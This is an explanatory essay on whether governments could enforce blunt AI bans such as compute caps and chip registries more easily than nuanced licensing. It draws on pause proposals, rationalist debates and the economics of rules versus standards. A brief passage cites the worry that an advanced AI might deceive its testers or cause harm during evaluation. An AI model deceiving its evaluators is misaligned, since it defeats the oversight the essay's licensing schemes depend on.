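# The argument that governments can enforce blunt AI bans but not nuanced regulation

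## Background: the proposals to halt AI and the distrust of government

Since 2023, a number of researchers and writers who think advanced AI could kill everyone have asked governments to stop people from building it. Many of them also doubt that governments regulate well. Some reconcile the two views by arguing that a state too clumsy to run a nuanced licensing system for AI might still be able to enforce a ban on the largest projects.

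The claim depends on a distinction between two kinds of law. A *blunt ban* is a prohibition simple enough that officials can tell from a few observable facts, with little expert judgement, whether someone has broken it. An example would be a law against training any AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. *Nuanced regulation* permits an activity under conditions that officials must assess case by case, as a drug regulator does when it weighs a new medicine's benefits against its side effects.

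### Compute, chips and frontier models

Developers build a system like ChatGPT by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, rather than by writing out rules for it to follow. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the parameters until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of a text. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text, so a network with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

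AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do a great many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A single H100 would need nearly 500 years to finish the training run above, while ten thousand connected H100s would need about two and a half weeks. This is why the biggest runs happen in large data centres full of specialised hardware, and people who want to restrict AI often start with the chips.

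A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. In March 2023 that meant GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, or on the number of AI chips one party may hold without monitoring. Most proposals for a halt include a compute cap because it is easier to write a number of operations into law than a level of intelligence.

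### The calls for a halt

For years, the people most worried about extinction from AI worked on making it safe rather than campaigning to slow it down. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objected to this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), where she wrote that her colleagues had "dismissed and ignored" the option. The reasons she collected from them were that slowing down would hand the lead to less careful developers, worldwide coordination looked hopeless, AI researchers were friends whom it would be unwise to antagonise, and regulators knew too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. Grace did not claim to have settled the matter, but she complained that people willing to spend years on a near-impossible technical problem had quickly given up on the political one.

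The subject became public three months later, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to a pause quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

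Much of the letter concerns what should happen during the six months. Laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and policymakers would set up new regulatory agencies, a system for tracking large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. The halt was meant to allow time for nuanced regulation. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute responded to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said most researchers considered total training computation a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover training runs above some threshold, but it did not name a figure. It also stressed that the pause would affect few developers, and that other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

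Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about the dangers of AI for about twenty years, refused to sign the letter because he thought it was far too weak. In TIME, on 29 March 2023, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, and that building it under present conditions would probably kill everyone on Earth. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years as *algorithmic progress* (better methods) allowed developers to get the same capability from less compute.

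Yudkowsky said in the article that, given a free hand, he might exempt AI systems trained only on problems in biology, but that he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters even slightly.

He also wrote explicitly that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In notes he added over the next two days, he denied having proposed a nuclear first strike and argued that anyone who advocates a law or a treaty ought to admit that it is backed by force. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. In the article he described what he believed survival required, and he wrote very little about whether real governments could carry it out.

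That question got more attention in September 2023, when Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organised the exchange of posts listed under EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reported that all the participants considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it could work and whether it would help. None of them would defend the six-month pause that many had signed for. Companies would probably spend the six months preparing their next big model anyway. Chips would keep improving, so developers might make one large jump when the pause ended instead of several small steps, a problem known as compute overhang. The laboratories that cared most about safety would also be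 the most likely to obey and lose ground.

People agreed more on what a working pause would look like. Governments would ban models above a compute threshold such as GPT-4's. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad through diplomatic pressure and by refusing to export chips to countries that stayed out. Smaller models would stay legal or be overseen by an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Belrose (2023) rejected the idea in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She doubted that anyone could establish a global pause that did what its advocates wanted. She also thought that the global institutions needed to enforce one would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

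No moratorium followed the letter, as Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) reported seven months later, in November.

### The range of policies

Several possible policies fall between leaving AI alone and shutting it down. They differ in how much they would restrict and in how much officials would have to find out.

| Policy | What developers must do | What officials must establish |
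|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Register large training runs; report data, safety methods and expected capabilities | Whether the developer has reported, and whether the report is true |
| Licensing | Obtain approval before training or releasing a frontier model | Whether this particular model is safe enough |
| Conditional pause | Stop when an agreed sign of danger appears | Whether the sign has appeared, and later whether the danger has passed |
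| Fixed-term pause | Stop training above a threshold for a set period | Whether anyone is training above the threshold |
| Total stop | Stop training above a threshold indefinitely | The same, everywhere and for as long as the stop lasts |

A milder policy can require more difficult judgements. Licensing is milder than a total stop, but an official who grants licences has to judge the inner workings of a system that its own developers do not fully understand. An official who enforces a total stop has to find out whether a training run is taking place and how large it is, which may be very hard but does not require understanding how the system works.

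The conditional pause probably needs the most judgment. Alexander described a version called the "surgical pause", in which the leading developers continue until just before AI becomes dangerous and then stop for as long as their lead over rivals allows. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could spend almost two years on safety research and still finish first. He pointed out that this works only if somebody can tell when danger is near and how big the lead is. *We're not ready* raises a different concern, that campaigners who asked for a pause now might get one that was binding only in some countries, or a temporary ban on large training runs that left developers free to improve existing models, refine their algorithms and stockpile hardware.

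Real proposals often combine bans with regulation. David Manheim's contribution to the 2023 debate, *What’s in a Pause?*, proposed registering every model larger than GPT-3 and creating three legal categories: forbidden models, models that need approval and models that developers may release freely. He also wanted each country to immediately pass a law, effective in 2025, that would forbid training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body. Manheim supported a moratorium in principle, but he thought an immediate temporary pause was impossible to monitor at that time, let alone enforce. So even some people who wanted a halt disputed from the beginning that it was the easy option.

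In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter calling for AI licensing in the United States. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for doing so. About 134,000 people have signed the statement.

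### Why rationalists distrusted the state

"Rationalists" here refers to the loose community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong. Its members care about reasoning well, many work in technology, and many took AI risk seriously long before governments did. Many are also libertarians or close to it.

Drug approval was a common complaint. Grace, for example, writes that the FDA barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander blames the cost and slowness of approval for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Economists and doctors dispute how large the toll is, but nearly everyone in the community accepted the charge.

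COVID-19 made the distrust worse. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a post written early in the pandemic, treats the official response as a trial run for how governments would handle AI. Governments had the precedent of SARS and clear warnings by February 2020, yet many lost a month they could have used to stock up on protective equipment and tests. Their failure against a familiar kind of threat gave little reason to expect institutions to handle AI better.

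Public choice economics supplied a theory for these examples. Economists in this tradition assume that politicians and officials pursue votes, budgets and careers much as business people pursue profit. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a rule will hire lobbyists to shape it, while most members of the public, who each stand to lose a few dollars, will not notice. One result is *regulatory capture*, in which a rule or agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. The LessWrong post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* applies this idea to AI, predicting that companies would present a new and more dangerous model as a slight improvement on an old one to avoid costly re-certification, as Boeing had done with the 737 MAX.

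The post said that governments are "basically incompetent" and beholden to special interests, which are separate failings. Incompetence is a lack of *state capacity*, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. A well-staffed, well-funded agency can still serve the industry it oversees, and an honest agency can fail to find out what that industry is doing. Hiring more inspectors may fix a lack of capacity, but it will not free an agency from industry influence. One commenter objected that "weak/compromised" described governments better than "bad", and that nobody had named another institution that could do the job.

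People from the same community have nonetheless asked the state for the most drastic thing it could do to an industry. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, written by someone who had spent years on technical safety research, addresses this apparent inconsistency by arguing that a shutdown need not violate libertarian principle. A factory owner who fills the neighbours' air with lead dust owes them compensation, and the paper argues that AI developers who risk everyone's lives owe it too. Since nobody would be left to collect after a catastrophe, developers should have to pay everyone they endanger in advance, and at an honest price they could not afford to continue. The paper concedes that no system exists for collecting payments on that scale, so it turns to states "as a last resort", with little hope that they will succeed.

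This answers the objection of principle, but it gives no reason to think that a government that mishandled vaccines and aircraft certification would be any better at stopping AI, and some rationalists thought it would not be. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which the United States shuts down OpenAI and Anthropic, forbids anyone to connect more than a handful of H100s, and still cannot rule out AI research everywhere. Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, share much of this distrust but have argued that a state could manage a halt.

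## The argument, premise by premise

The plainest version of the argument comes from a reader's comment on the EA Forum. The comment responds to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post sharing an essay by the economist, who argues that regulators lack the foresight to manage a new technology and that industries tend to capture them. The reader agreed that regulating AI would probably go badly, and for that reason preferred an international pause, which would involve "less need for government competence on detailed technical matters".

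The remark takes a good deal for granted, for instance that a government could find out who was breaking the pause, and that the cost would be worth bearing. Other writers have argued for these things separately, mostly in blog posts and comment threads. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Governments do badly at tasks that need expert judgement.
2. When officials make mistakes, they lean towards stopping things.
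3. A blunt ban needs only actions that weak bureaucracies can perform, and companies find it harder to capture than nuanced regulation.
4. AI development depends on *chokepoints*, stages of production with so few actors that controlling them controls the whole activity, so a breach would be visible.
5. Given the stakes, too much restriction is an acceptable price.

The conclusion is that a government too clumsy to regulate AI well could still stop people from building it.

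The idea that officials habitually refuse permission is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies bend complicated rules to suit themselves, since those companies, at least, would be getting permission. Habitual refusal would also make a blunt ban unnecessary, because an ordinary licensing agency would halt AI. Alexander relied mainly on the caution of officials when he wrote about a pause in 2023, and in 2024 Kokotajlo relied on the danger of regulatory capture.

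### Officials who refuse too much

Alexander grants in *Pause For Thought* that regulators do a lot of damage, but he says that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", usually preventing bad things but also preventing good ones. He says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has avoided major accidents since 1975 by not letting anyone build a nuclear plant until 2023. He overstates this, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and utilities brought dozens of reactors into service in the fifteen years after 1975. His other example is San Francisco, where he says housing officials approve almost nothing, so no badly designed house ruins anyone's view, but homes cost millions of dollars and thousands of people have nowhere to live. He argues that AI regulators with the same habits would slow progress by orders of magnitude or stop it, and that whatever they did approve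 would be safe.

He calls this a depressing prospect for anyone who expects AI to cause nothing worse than spam and some lost jobs, but a San Francisco level of obstruction might be worth accepting for someone who expects AI to destroy the world.

But the nuclear commission, the FDA and San Francisco's planners, which are all of Alexander's examples, are nuanced regulators that assess applications case by case. If their record is a guide, people who want AI stopped could get that result by asking for a licensing agency. Alexander's recommendation was close to this. He was willing to try either a surgical pause or a "regulatory pause", in which development stops until the government has an agency ready to examine frontier models. He wanted a strong version if other countries joined and a weaker one if they did not. He did not ask for a total stop, and he added that he did not entirely trust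 the government to handle even this correctly.

He comes closest to saying that an inept state can enforce a ban when he remarks that California has effectively banned building houses. He writes that if an anti-house radical had proposed this a century ago, people would have told her it would require a "hypercompetent police state". Matthew Barnett, who had argued in the same debate that an indefinite AI pause would need something like a global police state, disagreed. The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, so the idea was familiar a hundred years ago. Barnett wrote that people at the time would have rightly called it an intrusive expansion of government power. He also pointed out that an AI ban, unlike a housing ban, cannot tolerate exceptions, since stopping AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland.

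The remark about Switzerland weakens the argument more than the one about 1926. San Francisco can allow some houses to be built and still have a housing shortage, but a government that lets one frontier AI project through may have achieved nothing.

Alexander replied that something can be legally possible and still surprise people when it happens, as a 99% tax rate on the middle class would. He was surprised by how easily governments "effectively ban things without even trying", just by making them annoying. Reasoning from the details of AI, he didn't think the same thing could produce an AI pause lasting decades, but given how often such things had happened elsewhere, he had to say "maybe".

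Officials' caution may also depend on who is seeking approval. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* points out that the main US law on environmental review has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects, while many similar renewable energy projects get none. An AI company with good lobbyists might hope for similar exemptions. The same post also describes a scenario in which the US shuts down its AI development and loses influence over AI while other countries continue. So over-cautious officials would halt AI only if nearly every country capable of building it had such officials.

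### Rules that companies find hard to bend

Kokotajlo's version came out of an argument in a comment thread. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, had argued that governments were a poor protection against extinction. A reader asked whether companies, which care about next quarter's profit, were supposed to be better. Tabarrok replied that a farmer about to retire has a reason to look after the soil, because the sale price of the farm depends on it, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell.

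Kokotajlo answered that people who want AI regulated know well how regulation fails, and want it anyway because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was not satisfied. He had seen very little serious writing on how capture could make a catastrophe more likely. He thought that rules strict enough to satisfy people who expect disaster might cause one, either because the rules led to totalitarianism or because governments were worse than companies at making AI safe.

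Another commenter replied that a law could forbid governments to work on AI too. An advantage of a ban without exceptions, like the one Yudkowsky proposed in his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, is that it does not matter whether officials or companies would build the system more safely, because nobody may build it. The reply does not address Ngo's worry about totalitarianism, and a stricter ban probably increases that risk.

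Kokotajlo took regulatory capture more seriously than Ngo assumed. He said he had once called it the most likely outcome and had seriously questioned whether his own work was helping. The policies that politicians would consider in 2024 mostly had companies test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. He feared these would turn into a "selective pause" that missed the big companies that most needed to stop, and disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He liked the idea of a plain pause because he thought it would be "harder to get regulatory-captured than something more nuanced".

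He does not explain why, but a likely reason is that companies can influence safety tests with less public notice. Someone has to choose the tests, set the pass mark and decide whether a safeguard is good enough, and a company can argue its case on each decision, mostly out of public sight. If the rule instead bans training runs above a certain size, a company can try to change the number or break the law, and outsiders would probably notice either. Yudkowsky's willingness to give up his exemption for biology models if it complicated matters at all is consistent with this reasoning.

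Resistance to capture only protects a ban that already exists. Companies that cannot bend a ban have more reason to stop legislators from passing it, and Kokotajlo did not expect a pause to happen, because "the corporations are too powerful". In the same comment he called some of the more complicated proposals "strictly better" than a pause, and easier to get through politically. His minimal proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project, and to publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals. His maximal proposal would move all AGI research into a single United Nations project, where member countries would vote on each major training run after their own experts had debated its safety. That project would depend heavily on expert judgement. Kokotajlo saw a pause's resistance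 to capture as one consideration among several, and not the decisive one.

A debate on LessWrong in 2025 compared a shutdown with a "controlled takeoff", in which governments jointly allow AI to advance, but slowly and under supervision. Supporters of a shutdown said that both plans begin with the same difficult step, which is getting countries to agree to keep their AI chips where others can inspect them. A shutdown then requires preventing the chips from training anything more powerful, while a controlled takeoff requires repeatedly deciding whether the next system is safe enough. The supporters did not see why a government that had already agreed to inspections would find the last two or three steps to a full stop especially hard.

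One critic agreed that a shutdown was simpler but thought a controlled takeoff was more achievable. Most political leaders are over fifty, and advanced AI might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them, so the critic expected some of them to run government projects even under a treaty that banned private ones. Another critic had tested such agreements in war games and found that they often broke down. On that view, governments should use the time they have to do safety research with AI systems that people can still control, instead of counting on decades of calm.

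There was also a disagreement about how a shutdown would end. Shutdown supporters mostly want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and they would let an international body relax the ban once developers could make a convincing case for safety. That body would have to judge the case, so a shutdown postpones the task that officials are supposed to be bad at. The delay could still be valuable, because the judgement might be easier after thirty years of research.

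### Factories, chips and what people do with them

Alexander returned to the subject in July 2026 while defending Plan A, a detailed scheme for the United States and China to slow AI down together. Critics had called its chip rules Orwellian. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander (2026) compares them with American rules on Xanax, an addictive anxiety medicine. The factories that make Xanax and the pharmacies that buy it register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find this very annoying, but hardly anyone else notices. He thinks AI chip factories would be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

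The comparison makes the drug rules look a little more effective than they are, since criminals make and sell a lot of counterfeit Xanax. But this probably helps Alexander's case, because nobody can make an H100 in a garage the way a person with a pill press can make fake Xanax.

Governments would have to check how AI chips are used as well as count them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* is a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It says that governments could track where existing AI chips are and let them keep running existing systems such as ChatGPT. Making sure that nobody used them for new research would be "a challenge, but not an insurmountable one". A blunt ban depends on plain facts such as the absence of a factory or a shipment. It is harder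 to see from outside whether a working data centre is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), governance researchers at MIRI, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while letting people keep using current AI. *Verification*, or checking that other parties are keeping to the agreement, is a key part of the draft because the parties would not trust each other. A ban that also switched off ChatGPT would be simpler to police, but the drafters accepted some extra complexity so that the public would lose less.

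### Setting the limit too low

Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They defend this limit in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, another page on the book's website. Nobody knows how much computation dangerous AI would need, so any limit could be too low or too high. They admit that a limit that is too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects (nine H100s would cost at least $270,000), but they argue that "erring too high means everyone dies".

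Eight H100s would take about 60 years to perform a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is far below what frontier developers use. This margin is deliberate, and it is wide enough that officials do not have to know where the danger begins.

On this reasoning, raising the limit is worthwhile only if *b* > *p* × *D*, where *b* is the value of the extra work a higher limit would allow, *p* is the added probability of catastrophe, and *D* is the damage a catastrophe would do. Suppose that going from eight unmonitored chips to a thousand added a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss would be 8,000 lives, which is large compared with the benefit, since people could still do most of that work with monitored chips.

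Lowering the limit reduces how much the government needs to know about AI, but it also requires the government to keep track of many more people's hardware, which this comparison omits. A pause at GPT-4's size would have affected only a few developers, but many universities and small companies can afford nine chips. An inspector could still check each of them by counting chips, without any knowledge of AI, but would have far more places to visit.

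Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that the need for enormous computing power "won't last forever". People could study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works and invent methods that need fewer chips, so they want to ban research as well. That ban would be much less blunt, because officials would have to understand a piece of research to tell whether it broke the law.

Their argument is about where to draw the line once a government has decided to have one. Whether the policy is worthwhile at all is a bigger question, because a ban on frontier AI takes away much more than a hobbyist's ability to own a ninth chip. In 2023, Alexander estimated that there was about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. He also estimated that, without AI, there was a more than 50% chance that humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century, and he expected the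 cause to be engineered diseases or slow institutional decay. Someone with those beliefs cannot treat a permanent ban as the cautious choice, though Alexander did think that short, carefully timed pauses could help a lot.

In the thread under Tabarrok's post, Barnett argued that delaying AI could cost lives. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would otherwise prevent those deaths, a one-year pause has to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Kokotajlo accepted that threshold for anyone who cares mainly about the present generation, and thought a pause would easily exceed it. He guessed that a one-year pause starting right around the arrival of AGI would improve humanity's chances by at least ten percentage points and provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause.

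Kokotajlo guesses that the first year of a ten-year pause would add as much safety as the other nine combined. That favours a short pause at the right moment, which somebody would have to recognise. A government with poor expert judgement would have good reason to pause early and for longer, and people would face extra years of delay because of its ignorance.

### How much the claim promises

"Governments could enforce a ban" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that governments would find a ban easier to enforce than nuanced rules, which could be true even if they failed to enforce either. A stronger claim is that governments would enforce a ban reliably, and the strongest is that even incompetent governments would. People easily confuse these claims because evidence for the weakest also seems to support the others.

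| Writer | View of enforcement | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* | A pause needs less technical competence than regulation | International pause |
| Kokotajlo, replying to Tabarrok | A pause is harder to capture, but unlikely to happen | Public reporting, or a single UN project |
| Alexander in *Pause For Thought* | Clumsy rules can stop things by accident; a total stop might buy a few decades | Regulatory or surgical pause |
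| Alexander in 2026 | Governments can regulate chip factories with ordinary methods | Plan A |
| Scher and colleagues | Enforcement depends on verification between rivals | Agreement led by the United States and China |

The commenter and Kokotajlo make only the mild claim, and nobody in the table defends the strongest one. Alexander comes closest with his remark about California, but he was describing a state that obstructs builders one permit at a time, and he doubted that similar obstruction would hold AI back for decades. By 2026 he was arguing that governments could carry out a fairly complex set of chip regulations, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they can enforce only a blunt ban.

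A ban might also be useful without reliable enforcement. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* argues that making AGI research illegal would slow it down even if people could evade the law. Researchers generally want to publish, and they want to feel that society regards their work as good or at least neutral. The FBI might also discourage people if it felt entitled to investigate AGI projects, even if it had to find some loosely related crime to charge them with. This limited argument seems right, and such a ban would require very little of the state. The ban's value depends on how much one values delay.

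In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because everyone would still die, slightly later. So he needs a ban that works everywhere. He cites the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that countries can manage something of the kind without a world dictatorship, though he says it was neither easy nor trivial. He treats reliable enforcement as a condition the policy has to meet, not as a prediction about what governments will do.

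He wants a ban because engineers usually learn by trial and error, and he thinks the first serious error with a superhuman AI could leave no chance to try again. That concern has little to do with the quality of officials. Alexander describes a related worry in *Pause For Thought*, that an advanced AI might deceive its testers or be dangerous enough to do harm during the test. Even an excellent agency could not safely license such an AI.

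If the United States had brilliant, incorruptible regulators, the commenter who wanted a pause because it needs less competence would lose the main reason for preferring it to licensing. Yudkowsky would still want a ban, because he thinks the regulators would have no way to tell a safe superintelligence from a lethal one. He would also still want the limit drawn "sharply and conservatively", since nobody knows how much further developers can go before something goes wrong.

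Yudkowsky wrote that politicians were, in some cases, "a lot more sensible" than angry libertarian literature had led him to believe. People proposing a national ban on new data centres had asked him what he thought of it, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

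## Why a simple rule may ask less of a government

Economists and legal scholars studied when governments should use crude rules long before anyone proposed banning AI. Some of their work supports the idea that a blunt ban needs less from officials. But one well-known analysis seems to favour case-by-case judgement for an industry with as few projects as frontier AI.

### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

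Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance how fast drivers may go. A law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver's speed was unreasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that rules usually take more work to create, since lawmakers have to settle their content before anyone acts, but that standards take more work to apply, both for people who want to know what the law allows and for the courts that judge them later.

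If a law costs *F* to write and *c* each time somebody applies it, then *n* cases cost *F* + *nc* in total. Suppose that a good numerical rule for AI training costs $21 million to work out and $50,000 to apply to each model, while a general duty to train models safely costs $1 million to write and $250,000 to apply. The rule costs $20 million more at the start and saves $200,000 per model, so it becomes the cheaper option only after 100 models:

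*n* = (21,000,000 − 1,000,000) / (250,000 − 50,000) = 100

The dollar figures are invented, but they show why speed limits make sense. Millions of people drive, so the cost per driver of choosing a number is tiny. Far fewer people train frontier models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 24 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. With the invented costs, a rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have paid for itself by then. Lawmakers would probably also have to revise the threshold as training methods improved, and each revision would repeat some of the cost of writing it.

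So neither the number of cases nor the small number of companies gives much reason to prefer a rule here. Basu and Dixit (2017) argue that governments can regulate an industry more easily when it has few firms, and that many small ones may be "Too Small to Regulate". Having few companies should make a ban on frontier training easier to enforce, but it should make licensing easier too.

A supporter of a ban can answer that a *blunt* rule would not cost $21 million to write. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) again treats these as different questions. Lawmakers can set a single number or several hundred pages of required tests in advance, and both are rules. Most of the $21 million would go on finding a limit that stops dangerous models and spares safe ones. Lawmakers who are willing to stop many safe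 models can quickly pick a low number. Their rule would then be cheaper than the standard from the first case, but the public would lose the harmless projects it prohibits.

The administrative savings are small either way. Judging all 165 models individually, at $250,000 each, would cost about $41 million, a small sum for a large government. If such a government really can't run a licensing system, the reason has to be something that money can't quickly fix, perhaps a shortage of people who can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, pressure from the industry, or the impossibility of correcting a mistake.

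Kaplow's analysis does support simple rules where mistakes are irreversible. A court decides what a standard requires only after somebody has acted, which is too late if the act killed everyone. Under a numerical rule, a developer knows before the training run begins whether it is allowed. But a licensing agency can also decide beforehand, so this is a strong argument against leaving AI to lawsuits and a much weaker one against licences. Preferring a ban to licences requires believing that the agency might approve something lethal, and how likely that is depends on how good its experts are.

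### Judgement and volume

In *Solutions When the Solution is the Problem*, Pritchett and Woolcock (2004) tried to explain why governments in poor countries manage some public services and fail at others. They sort tasks in two ways. A task is discretionary if the people doing it must make decisions using information that nobody can fully specify in advance. It is transaction-intensive if it requires very many separate dealings, usually face to face.

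Setting interest rates takes judgement but few decisions, and Pritchett and Woolcock say that "10 smart people" can handle such work. Vaccination takes thousands of staff, but nearly every child of a given age gets the same injection, so a nurse can follow a script. Treating sick patients takes both judgement and a large staff. Large bureaucracies do worst at this, partly because a supervisor cannot easily tell, even afterwards, whether a doctor made the right decision. Pritchett and Woolcock group banking regulation with treating patients.

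AI policies can go on the same two scales. In the table, a licensing review means that officials decide whether a model has done well enough in their tests to go ahead. A safety case is the developer's written argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough, and officials check it for flaws.

| Policy | Judgement needed in each case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Little, once officials have settled how to count operations | Few, if the cap is near the frontier |
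| Chip registry | Little; officials match chips to records | Very many; every sale, transfer and site |
| Licensing review | A lot | Few |
| Safety-case review | Most of all | Few models, but many separate judgements about each, and more when it changes |

The compute cap would be the easiest to enforce, as people who favour a blunt ban would expect. Like vaccination, a chip registry would be tedious to run, but the government would mostly need careful clerks.

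Licensing fits this argument poorly because, like monetary policy, it may need only a small, skilled staff. Quite a few countries with bad schools and corrupt police have a competent central bank. A government that cannot staff ten thousand offices well may still be able to staff one. If fifty capable people are enough to license frontier models, the state's general incompetence is a weak reason to prefer a ban.

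The comparison with central banks makes licensing look more workable than it is, though. Central bankers have decades of data and agree on much of what it shows. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI system more capable than any before it. A central bank can also reverse a mistaken rate cut at its next meeting, while a regulator may not be able to undo the harm from licensing a dangerous system.

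Pritchett and Woolcock's two scales do not measure the temptation to take bribes, which can undermine even a task that needs no judgement. Ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million, so a smuggler could afford to offer a registry clerk a very large bribe to lose one record.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) has similar doubts about officials but recommends something quite different. The paper assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. It also assumes that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, since the risks are changing fast and many safety practices are new. It therefore advises governments to start with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, while closely monitoring how developers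 follow them and urgently building their own expertise. Governments can add more specific rules later.

This is a good argument against a 300-page safety code but a weaker one against a compute cap, because an official can forbid a training run without knowing which safeguards the developer should install. The plan also relies on regulators becoming competent before dangerous AI arrives. If competence takes ten years and dangerous AI takes three, a government that followed this advice would spend those three years regulating by principles it could not yet apply well.

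### What an inspector can see

Economists usually prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it, because a tax allows people to carry on when the activity is worth more to them than the harm it does. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explains why governments often restrict quantities instead, using examples such as the American blue laws, which forbid selling alcohol on Sundays. If the government taxed Sunday sales, shopkeepers could record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to go through the accounts to prove it. When Sunday sales are illegal, the inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any passer-by can see that it is open and complain.

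In the model, an enforcer, who may be an official seeking promotion or an annoyed neighbour, gains *A* from convicting somebody. Proving a case in court costs *c*. Finding a breach of the ban costs nothing, but finding an unpaid tax costs *K*. The enforcer will therefore act on the ban whenever *A* > *c*, but on the tax only when *A* > *K* + *c*. If *A* is 10, *c* is 4 and *K* is 8, the enforcer acts on the ban but not the tax. If *c* rises above 10, the enforcer acts on neither.

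A ban is still a crude policy, but it can be only slightly worse than an ideal tax and much better than the same tax left unenforced. Suppose that each firm in an industry does 10 units of harm, and that a quarter of the firms gain 12 from operating while the rest gain 2. The ideal policy is a credible tax of 10, which would leave only the first quarter in business, for an average net gain of 0.5 per firm. A ban closes every firm, for a net gain of zero. If nobody enforces the tax, all the firms operate, for an average net loss of 5.5.

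Glaeser and Shleifer compare bans with taxes, but their reasoning applies fairly well to licences too. For a licence with safety conditions, *K* is the cost of finding out whether the developer has met them, and that cost could be very high.

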